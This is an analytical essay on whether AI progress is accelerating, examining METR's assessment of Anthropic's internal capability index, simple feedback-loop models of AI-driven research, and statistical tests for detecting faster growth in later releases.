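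METR says its ratio is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it added data from models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi thinks the released models alone could still support the claim that Mythos Preview was a step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

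The size of the gain supports him. Anthropic gained about 14 more points in the year after October 2025 than it would have at the old rate, because its pace rose from 15 points a year to 29. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend, which accounts for roughly 40% of those extra points. If the pace had returned to 15 points a year after that jump, the year's gain would have been about 21 points. This comparison is approximate because the 5.8 comes from the April edition of the AECI, and later editions may have changed the scale.

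A jump may still explain part of the ratio. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the data quite well. As a rough check, half a year at 15 points a year, a jump of 5.8 points and half a year at about 24 points a year add up to some 25 points, not far below the 29 that METR's trend implies. If so, Anthropic's pace is now about 60% higher than before Mythos Preview, and the rest of the measured acceleration came from the jump and will not recur unless there is another.

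The extra models also provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's chart as two public models, and their scores differ from those models' scores by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay infers that the models in each pair share their initial training. If so, an unusually good training run would raise both scores in a pair, much as a single lucky model can affect a trend in record scores.

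Combining released and unreleased models can also distort a slope if some are dated by release and others by the end of training. Suppose a company releases each model two months after finishing it. If an analyst plots an early model at its release and the latest one at the end of training, 14 months of progress appear to fit into 12 months. The measured slope is then 17% too high, which would raise a true ratio of 1.6 to about 1.9. Using end-of-training dates for every model avoids this.

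### A slow start can look like a later acceleration

A slope ratio can be high because the earlier period was slow. METR gives this as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration, since Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually low. If the company's normal pace were 18 points a year instead of 15, a current pace of 29 would give a ratio of 1.6. The normal pace would have to be 22 points a year for the ratio to fall to 1.3, the low end of METR's plausible range.

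The public ECI can be used to check whether Anthropic's own models began improving faster. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is fixed at 130, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, close to METR's break date. It scored 142.5 in an early edition of the index and several points more in later ones, so the table uses three possible values for its score.

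| Assumed ECI of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Points a year to Claude Fable 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 11.0 | 26.7 | 2.4 |
| 146 | 12.5 | 23.8 | 1.9 |
| 148 | 14.1 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

These ratios cover most of METR's 95% interval, even though they use no private models and mostly public tests. This makes it less likely that the acceleration comes only from Anthropic's choice of internal benchmarks. But each ratio rests on three models, and the last period includes the move to a larger class of model. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the two configurations of the same underlying model. The check therefore cannot distinguish a jump from a lasting change in pace, or show whether the slower start was normal.

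### Tasks that are easy to grade

The AECI mainly measures well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) describes these as tasks that a program or a language model can grade, unlike "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. As with the ECI, progress may have been faster on well-specified tasks than on the rest of research work.

If half of the work that matters is well specified and progress on it is now 1.9 times as fast, while the pace on the other half is unchanged, the average pace has risen by only 45%. Nobody knows the real proportions. METR says it is even less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader, less well-specified tasks.

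Naam compares benchmark trends with company data, which give reason to doubt that benchmark gains carry over fully to real work. But these data do not directly test METR's finding, because they include little or nothing from Anthropic, which had not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

METR also lists reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some of Anthropic's growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, so an average since October 2025 would understate the latest pace. AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects. Good benchmark scores may matter little until a model is reliable enough for people to hand it a whole task, at which point a small gain in score can change a lot of work.

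### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If each doubling of training compute adds a fixed number of index points, then compute that doubles at a steady rate adds the same number of points each year. Compute would have to double faster to raise the index's slope.

If compute did not cause the speedup, other sources of progress, such as better algorithms, training data and training methods, must have sped up by more than the overall rate did. Suppose that growing compute contributed half of the earlier 15 points a year and still contributes the same 7.5. The other sources must then have gone from 7.5 to 21.5 points a year, nearly three times as much. The half is only an assumption, but if compute made any steady contribution, the other sources sped up by more than 1.9 times.

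METR thinks AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR's estimate is about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the share due to AI must have grown since then.

On these figures, AI accounts for about 11 of the 14 extra points a year. Without its extra help, the pace would have been about 18 points a year instead of 29, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6. If AI caused the entire acceleration, the multiplier would be 1.9. By this calculation, Anthropic is slightly below its threshold, but METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Zvi quotes, reads the findings and the policy as showing that the threshold "has already been crossed".

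The disagreement depends partly on what the pace would have been without AI. The calculation assumes that the earlier pace would have continued, but progress might have slowed as the easiest improvements ran out. In that case, AI would also have offset the slowdown, and its effect would be larger than the change in slope suggests. Anthropic's researchers were also already using AI before October 2025, so the earlier pace includes some of its help.

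Anthropic's staff estimated much larger effects in informal Slack polls. Employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for the whole company.

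Even if staff answered the polls accurately, the company's pace of research would be uncertain, because research also needs experiments, which require compute. A twelvefold gain in staff productivity would multiply the pace by 3.5 if the pace rose with the square root of productivity, and by 1.9 if it rose with the fourth root. The polls are compatible with METR's estimate, but they cannot confirm it without some knowledge of how individual productivity affects overall progress.

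The amount of code is a more objective measure, but it has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding tools alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. A simple model for this kind of calculation gives code and other work equal weight by treating output as the square root of their product. Eight times the code, with no change in other work, then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the true gain is smaller.

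METR was told that research at Anthropic had sped up mainly because AI assists people, and less because of AI's fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw some signs that these would soon play a larger role. The interviews and surveys are consistent with a doubling caused by AI, but the public version omits most of the more detailed evidence for the 80% estimate.

### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted information, which some of them did. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

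The public can therefore see the AECI result better than the rest of the case, but METR also relied on hidden evidence for its conclusion. Readers cannot tell how much that evidence should add to their confidence. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

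There are some reasons to trust that judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. METR also changed its mind after seeing the data. But Anthropic supplied that data, and the two employees who worked most closely with METR also did some of the analysis. Another evaluator with the same access could repeat the assessment without revealing the secrets, but the public would still depend on experts' judgement.

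Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day the assessment came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would have harmed Anthropic commercially and shown other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

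McCandlish also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and its position relative to the Responsible Scaling Policy. That report could settle several of the questions above without revealing research methods. It would help to include the slope ratio with and without unreleased models, the ratio for models of a single size, and the AECI recalculated on a fixed set of benchmarks.

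### Why the public frontier stayed nearly straight

Anthropic's pace could double without steepening the public trend because Anthropic was not leading that trend when the acceleration began. In September 2025, GPT-5 held the public record with 150. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146, Anthropic was four points behind. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's best model. Overtaking OpenAI added almost 5 points to Anthropic's gain over about eight months, or about 7 points a year. The other 17 of Anthropic's roughly 24 points a year matched OpenAI's progress.

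The same effect may be one reason why Mythos Preview was so far above Anthropic's line on the AECI. That line runs through Anthropic's own models, while the public line runs through the best models from any company. A company that trails the leaders and then catches up will be well above its own trend when it reaches the leaders' trend.

Unreleased models delay the public record of capability growth. Models 2, 3 and 4 count in METR's estimate from the summer and autumn of 2026, but they can affect the public record only if Anthropic releases them or models built on them. A constant delay would not change the slope of the public trend, but any change in slope would appear later in public data than in Anthropic's internal data.

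Catching up can raise Anthropic's slope only until it takes the lead. After that, continued growth at 1.9 times its earlier pace must also steepen the public frontier, unless Anthropic doesn't release its best models. Claude Fable 5.2's 3.6-point lead over the next-best model in November may be an early sign of this.

The public capability frontier could steepen without any company speeding up, if a company that had always improved faster overtook a slower leader. Todd describes a similar effect in the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's ten times, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased, even without a change in either company's growth rate.

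## One step up or a continuing feedback loop

Whether the public trend keeps steepening after Claude Fable 5.2 depends on why progress sped up. Some causes raise scores once, and others add the same number of extra points every year. An AI R&D feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better ones, can add a growing number each year.

| Cause | Effect on the ECI | What ends it |
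|---|---|---|
| One unusually large training run | A jump, then the old slope | Nothing, but the jump happens only once |
| A new training method, scaled up from a small base | A steeper slope for a while, then the old slope from a higher level | The method comes to use a large share of the compute |
| Faster growth in spending | A steeper straight line | Spending stops growing at the new rate |
| A weak feedback loop | A slope that rises and then settles | People and compute stop growing |
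| A strong feedback loop | A slope that keeps rising | A limit outside the loop, such as the time a training run takes |

### A minimal model of the loop

A feedback loop doesn't have to produce acceleration. Better AI makes research faster, but the next improvement is usually harder to find.

Suppose each generation of AI scores 5 ECI points more than the last, and the first takes 4 months to develop, a pace of 15 points a year. Each generation needs *h* times as much research as the one before, and each makes research *s* times as fast. If the company never adds people or computers, then

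next development time = current development time · *h*/*s*

The slope rises if *s* is greater than *h*, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if *s* is smaller. For the slope to rise, each gain in capability has to speed up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next gain. The table gives the months per generation when *h* is 2.

| Generation | *s* = 1.5 | *s* = 2 | *s* = 2.5 |
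|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 5.3 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Third | 7.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Fourth | 9.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Fifth | 12.6 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Sixth | 16.9 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Points a year in the sixth | 3.6 | 15 | 46 |

When *s* is 1.5, each generation makes research 50% faster, but progress still slows to a quarter of its original pace. When *s* is 2.5, total development time stays under 20 months however many generations there are, so the formula reaches infinity in finite time.

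In practice, training and testing a model takes time. If no generation can take less than a month, the slope in the last column stops rising at the eighth generation, and the score then rises by a steady 60 points a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth cannot reach infinity unless the time for one trip round the loop, which it calls the generation time, rapidly approaches zero. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but finite at every date, so the slope could keep rising without the score ever reaching infinity.

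*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) builds a similar model, in which "recursive gain" corresponds to *s* and "frontier hardness" to *h*. It also includes the delay before better AI speeds up research, and allows for some of the gain to be lost along the way. If a company takes months to start using a better AI model in its research, its feedback loop is slower than its training times suggest.

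### A loop can double the pace and stop there

AI companies do add people and compute every year. Suppose these inputs together multiply by *G* each year. The pace is steady when their growth during one generation, combined with the help from AI, exactly covers the extra work. If a generation takes *T* years, this means *G*ᵀ · *s* = *h*, and so

slope = 5/*T* = 5 · ln *G* / ln(*h*/*s*)

With *h* at 2, the pace settles at these levels, whatever the value of *G*:

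| Speed-up of research per generation (*s*) | Final pace, compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 | 1.9 times |
| 1.5 | 2.4 times |
| 1.8 | 6.6 times |
| 2 or more | Keeps rising |

METR measured a ratio of 1.9 at Anthropic. A loop with *s* = 1.4, well below the threshold of 2, would produce that ratio, and growth would then accelerate no further.

According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold of a doubling caused by AI. Meeting it would likewise show that AI has a large effect on research, but not that the effect will keep growing.

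The two kinds of loop also look alike at first. Suppose people and compute grow eightfold a year, which gives 15 points a year without AI. (Real inputs have grown more slowly, but the inputs in this example also stand in for larger training runs.) If AI then begins to help, and *s* is 1.4, the pace rises towards 29 points a year, with about three quarters of the increase in the first year. During that year the trend bends upward, just as it would above the threshold.

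The model's weakest assumption is that *s* stays fixed. An AI system that writes code and chooses experiments speeds up more of the research than one that only writes code. If *s* grows in this way, a loop can begin below the threshold and cross it later.

### Explanations that need no loop

Reinforcement learning could have caused a temporary acceleration, because companies scaled it up from a very low base. Suppose it uses 1% of a company's training compute, and the company multiplies that amount by ten every six months while total compute doubles. The share rises to 5% after six months and 25% after a year, and would reach 100% within the next six months. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total.

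*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's new test suite, predicted on these grounds that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The ECI showed no slowdown up to November 2026. Growth could still slow in 2027, but each new record on or above the trend is evidence against the prediction.

A larger model can also cause a jump. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch AI's data that each tripling of training compute adds about 7 ECI points. At that rate, a model trained with 2.4 times the usual compute would score 5.8 points above trend, which is how far Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's earlier trend line. The comparison is loose because Anthropic measured that distance on its own index, but it gives an idea of how large a training run could account for the jump. To gain another 5.8 points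 over the trend this way, Anthropic would have to increase compute by a further factor of 2.4 on top of its usual growth.

A jump followed by a steeper straight line fits METR's data quite well, as dprkay found. METR's ratio can't distinguish this single step up from a continuing feedback loop, because it compares two straight lines and the newer one covers only a year. If there was a single step, Anthropic's next models should improve at a constant pace, perhaps 60% faster than the old one.

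According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR favors AI as the main cause of the acceleration because a hiring spree, a new store of data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but none of them explains why it lasted. This is a good argument against any single event as the main cause, but a weaker one against an input that keeps growing faster than before, which could raise the pace for as long as the money lasts.

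Spending is such an input. Hyperdimensional reports that some sceptics think Anthropic's progress comes from spending on compute, which is growing even faster than capability. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but each unit has become more expensive. Naam adds that their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

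METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster answers only part of this question, because companies also use compute for experiments and for running their AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A company could therefore use much more compute for research without its training runs growing any faster.

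Still, doubling the pace takes a lot of extra spending. In the model above, the slope is proportional to ln *G*, so doubling it through inputs alone means squaring *G*. A company that had been tripling its research inputs every year would have to increase them ninefold every year instead.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure supports both readings. Researchers would be unlikely to increase their use that much if the AI were useless, so the growth is a sign of a feedback loop. But the share cannot grow 100-fold again once it exceeds 1%, so the growth is partly a one-time change in how OpenAI works.

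### The case for compounding

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has changed its view of the loop twice in a year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) predicted that full automation of coding would take three to five years longer than the group's previous model had predicted. An important reason was that the group now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated.

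METR's assessment contradicted that expectation. Zvi quotes Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, as saying that METR's numbers, if correct, put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland's median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that could take over AI research, moved from about 2030 to 2027. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had put the probability of trends accelerating as they did at about 4%.

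Adding 80% of the extra pace in METR's figures to the old pace gives a speed-up from AI alone of about 1.7. Progress in 2027 then depends on whether this speed-up stays constant or compounds. If it stays at 1.7, the year would bring 1.7 years of progress at the old pace. If it doubles over the year, from 1.7 to 3.4, the year would bring about 2.5 years of progress. In 2028, a constant speed-up would bring another 1.7 years of progress, compared with 4.9 if the speed-up doubles again.

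The AI Futures forecasters expect something like a continuing feedback loop. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Zvi agrees with the direction of these changes but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

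Compounding can continue only if no bottleneck stops it. METR found no evidence that algorithms, data or compute would seriously limit Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but it said that it was not confident in this assessment and that its understanding of these limits had changed several times as new information came in. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis.

METR thinks AI's share of the acceleration grew after late 2025. If so, and if the pace was close to double throughout, AI's contribution must have increased while the other causes faded. That is what one would expect if *s* were rising. But a nearly constant pace during the year would also mean that compounding had not yet appeared in the results.

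Todd suggests watching Anthropic's index more closely than Epoch AI's for signs of a loop. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more agentic and coding tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of the public ECI. He thinks coding agents matter more for starting a loop. Todd has also extrapolated Anthropic's data on the share of its research that AI carries out. Zvi reports that, on that trend, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and come close to automating it by the end of that year.

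Even fully automating AI research would not guarantee a rising slope. In the minimal model, each new generation still takes more resources to develop than the last, so the slope rises only if automated researchers improve faster than the required resources grow.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the distance to the threshold. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep it going without any growth in people, compute or other outside inputs. Their condition is a product of three numbers:

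return to research · effect of capability on research effort · effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. Both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

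The last number is about 6.5, assuming better algorithms raise the ECI as much as the same multiple of compute would. The middle number then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more ECI point has to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

To estimate the real figure, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Evidence for any speed-up was inconclusive when the older model came out, in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up from Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, this is

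ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% per point. For the 5-point generations of the minimal model, the two estimates correspond to an *s* of about 1.5 and an *h* of about 2.2. The loop is below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high.

Other figures for the speed-up give quite different results:

| Speed-up over 16 points | Effect per ECI point |
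|---|---|
| 1.4 times (low end of METR's survey of technical workers) | 2% |
| 1.7 times (AI's share of the acceleration METR measured) | 3% |
| 2 times (high end of the survey) | 4% |
| 4 times (Anthropic staff, Claude Mythos Preview) | 9% |
| 11.7 times (needed to reach the threshold) | 15% |

The second row probably understates the help, because some of it went into offsetting harder research.

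Anthropic's staff have since reported a twelvefold speed-up in the Slack polls. The model they were using is better than Claude Mythos 5, and so at least 23 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes the average gain in speed-up at most 11% per point. However, the threshold depends on the gain over the latest points rather than the average, and the reported speed-up had doubled since Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model is less than about 4.5 points better, the most recent gain was above 15% per point. Staff estimates are too unreliable to establish this, and they describe people's own productivity rather than total research effort.

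The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all parts of AI development are counted. That figure raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7%, below their own estimate of 9%. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's figure suggests, the threshold rises again. The data therefore do not firmly place the loop on either side of the threshold.

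Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues calculate a factor of less than 2. On their scale, Naam's range corresponds to an effect of 1.5% to 3% per point, or a total speed-up by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points. The disagreement is about as large as the gap between cautious estimates of AI's help and what Anthropic's staff report.

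Company data give Naam some support. He calculates that AI completes 80% of real tasks only when they are no longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in AI's favour, and about 9 minutes at Google. Projections from the ECI and METR's time horizons give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. When AI handles only short tasks, people still do much of the planning and checking, which limits how much AI can speed up research today. But the threshold depends on how much each new generation adds, which a low starting level doesn't determine.

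Naam expects progress to be very rapid by the standards of almost any other technology, but he doesn't expect a sudden explosion. He says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to keep rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

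This condition could be tested directly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%. A company could compare teams using each model and publish the difference. Repeating the comparison with every release would show whether *s* is rising, which can't be determined from benchmark scores alone.

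### An acceleration that runs out

Crossing the threshold once does not mean staying above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which begin when AI becomes good at improving one part of model development and end when the other parts limit progress.

Suppose training a model involves two processes, each taking half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55. Even infinite efficiency would cut it only to 50, a twofold gain worth about 4.5 ECI points, and the tenfold improvement already delivers 3.9 of them. An analyst would see the slope rise for a few releases and then fall back, even though AI was still improving that process.

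It is probably easiest for AI to improve the parts where a computer can check the result, such as making a program run faster. Some of these parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed, however good the AI is.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about this kind of work. According to Noahpinion's summary, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved suddenly, because a very persistent researcher can find many easy improvements that people have missed. He therefore expects a similar leap in AI's ability to improve itself. Cunningham and colleagues say that one of the best arguments against acceleration is that such improvements will be exhausted. Both can be right, since progress could accelerate until the easy improvements run out.

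Better algorithms may also depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that much past algorithmic progress works mainly at large scale. In the extreme case, AI could invent excellent algorithms, but capability would still stall until the company had enough compute to use them. Revenue from better AI can relieve this limit by paying for more compute. This is also a feedback loop, but it is slower and depends on building data centres. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

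A loop could also be strong in some fields and weak in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mainly in software, mathematics and other work that is easy to check. The ECI leans towards the same fields, so it could curve upward while AI's usefulness in other work kept growing at its old pace.

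## What later releases would have to show

A one-time jump in capability and a continuing feedback loop can produce the same scores for a year or more. Later releases can distinguish them if people agree on what to measure before the scores come out. Otherwise, people can choose the starting date that gives the answer they prefer. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic's slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on where the company placed the break in the trend.

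### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test how quickly their method would detect faster progress. In a typical simulation, they created about 600 models spread over ten years. The models' true capability rose along a straight line until the start of 2027 and along a steeper one afterwards, with random noise added. They also created 30 benchmarks, whose difficulty kept rising at the original pace.

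They gave each model a random quarter of the benchmarks, calculated its scores with the index's S-curve and kept only the scores between 5% and 95%. They then estimated every model's capability again using only these scores, not the true values. Next, they fitted two joined lines, mainly to the record models, and estimated the break date as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes exceeded a set threshold.

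With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Much larger accelerations took almost as long to detect. Noise had a far greater effect on detection time, which was 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half to four times the baseline level. Detection was also 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did.

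The method detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that Ho and colleagues ran without one. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Epoch AI suggests in its summary of the paper that the method could give an early warning of rapid acceleration, but most of its warnings could be false. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the method never missed one, it would raise 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones in 100 periods.

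Fast detection is probably one reason for the false alarms, because few records are set within a few months. If two records come out two months apart and each score is typically off by 1.2 points, the slope between them has a standard error of about 10 points a year. A steady slope of 14 points a year would then look like 28 or more about one time in twelve, and searching for the most favourable break date would make such errors more likely.

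The method also misses real changes just below its threshold. On the real data, Ho and colleagues found a slope ratio of 1.95 for 2024, short of the 2 they required. A lower threshold would have caught that acceleration but also raised more false alarms. They describe their method as ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations that other evidence can confirm.

Gradual accelerations are harder to detect than sudden ones. Suppose the score rises 14.2 points a year. If that rate doubles overnight, the score is 14.2 · *t* points above the old trend line after *t* years. If the rate instead climbs steadily to double over a year, the score is only ½ · 14.2 · *t*² points above the line during that year.

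| Time since the change began | Sudden doubling | Doubling spread over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.6 points above the old line | 0.4 |
| 6 months | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 14.2 | 7.1 |

The gradual path takes eight and a half months to get as far above the line as the sudden one does in three. It also has no clear date for a method that looks for a single break to find. Ho and colleagues suggest borrowing from sequential testing, which is designed for data that arrive over time. Every new release gives an analyst another chance to see an acceleration that isn't there. Sequential tests set stricter limits to keep the risk of a false alarm across all the checks at a chosen level.

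### A worked test on the September line

Epoch AI's September 2026 forecast can serve as a test because it predates most of the scores it covers. The forecast line rises by 14.2 points a year. The upper edge of its 90% prediction interval was 5.5 points above the line on 3 September 2026 and will be 6.4 points above it on 1 January 2027. If the interval keeps widening at that rate, the upper edge will rise by about 16.9 points a year.

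Now let the true slope change to *b* points a year on 3 September. The expected record starts on the line, 5.5 points below the edge, and gains *b* − 16.9 points on the edge each year. It therefore reaches the edge after

*t* = 5.5 / (*b* − 16.9) years

If *b* is 16.9 or less, the expected record never reaches that point, so a lasting increase in pace of almost a fifth could go unnoticed indefinitely. The table adds two paths on which the slope rises steadily from 14.2 instead of jumping. On one of them, the slope rises by 7 points per year each year, which is about the fastest rise consistent with the record scores up to June 2026.

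| Slope after 3 September 2026 | Expected record passes the upper edge | Slope at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 14.2 points a year | Never | 14.2 |
| Jumps to 20 | After 21 months, in June 2028 | 20 |
| Jumps to 28.4, double the old slope | After 6 months, in February 2027 | 28.4 |
| Rises by 7 every year | After 20 months, in May 2028 | 26 |
| Rises by 14.2 every year | After 13 months, in October 2027 | 30 |

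If the growth rate jumps to 20 points a year and stays there, the index crosses the edge within about a month of when it would if the rate rose steadily by 7 points a year each year. An analyst therefore cannot tell the two apart from the crossing date, even though by then the first rate is constant and the second has nearly doubled and is still rising.

Claude Fable 5.2 was at or just inside the edge in mid-November, only ten weeks after the starting date. Even a doubled slope would have brought the expected record only to about 170.7 by then, below the model's 173.4 or 174. If the starting date is left open, a doubling can be made to fit Fable 5.2 almost exactly. A doubling that started on 9 June would give an expected record of 174.1 in mid-November, but it would also give 168.6 in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166 or 167.

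### Why one record above the edge proves little

If the old trend continues and errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the next ten records will be above the interval and a 9% chance that at least two will be.

A one-off jump can also put a record above the interval's upper edge without any change in the growth rate. If scores had jumped by 6 points on 3 September and then kept growing at the old rate of 14.2 points a year, the expected record would have been above the edge at first but inside the interval by January, because the interval widens.

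Each new record must also beat the previous one. The September line doesn't reach Fable 5.2's score until the end of March 2027, so any model that beats Fable 5.2 before then will be above the line, even if progress has returned to its old pace. A run of records above the line this winter would therefore be weaker evidence than it looks. Including the best new model from each large company, whether or not it takes the lead, would help.

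Comparing Fable 5.2's score with the September edge also mixes two versions of the index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index switched to the Bayesian method on 4 November, days before Fable 5.2 came out.

### The need for a second rise

One unusual model distorts a slope less than it distorts a single distance from the trend line. The slope first rose in 2024, by about 90% according to Epoch AI, to 14.2 points a year. If growth is superexponential, the slope in a later period has to be higher than that.

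A higher slope in later releases would show that 2024 was not the only step, but it could come from either a second single step or lasting acceleration. To distinguish the two, analysts would have to compare the slope just after the new rise with the slope in the following period. The slope would rise again only if acceleration continued.

| Path | September 2024 to June 2026 | September 2026 to September 2027 | September 2027 to September 2028 |
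|---|---|---|---|
| Steady line | 14.2 points a year | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| One new step, in September 2026 | 14.2 | 20 | 20 |
| Slope rises by 2.6 every year | 14.2 | 18.4 | 21.0 |
| Slope rises by 7 every year | 14.2 | 25.4 | 32.4 |

The third path uses the curvature that best fits the scores up to June 2026. It looks much like the single step for the first year after that. In the second year, the single step's slope stays at 20, while the third path's slope rises by 2.6.

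### How long the periods have to be

Whether anyone could see a difference of 2.6 depends on how precisely the slopes can be measured. The standard error of a fitted slope is

*s* / √(Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²)

Here *s* is the typical distance of the records from their line, *t*ᵢ is the release date of record *i* in years, and *t̄* is the average release date. For the 13 reasoning records, *s* is about 1.2 points, so the standard error of their slope is 0.63. The slope is 14.2, with a 90% interval of roughly 13.1 to 15.3 if we treat the published scores as exact and the records' deviations from the line as independent.

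The next table applies the formula to future records, assuming a new record every two months with the same scatter. The last column gives the increase over 14.2 that an analyst would detect four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Length of the new period | Records | Standard error of the slope | Detectable increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 3.2 | 8.2 points a year |
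| 12 months | 7 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 18 months | 10 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 24 months | 13 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Extending the period from six months to twelve more than halves the smallest detectable increase, because a longer period contains more records and spreads them further apart. After one year, a slope above about 17 or below about 12 would be hard to reconcile with a steady 14.2. A slope below about 12 would also suggest that the speed-up of 2024 was temporary.

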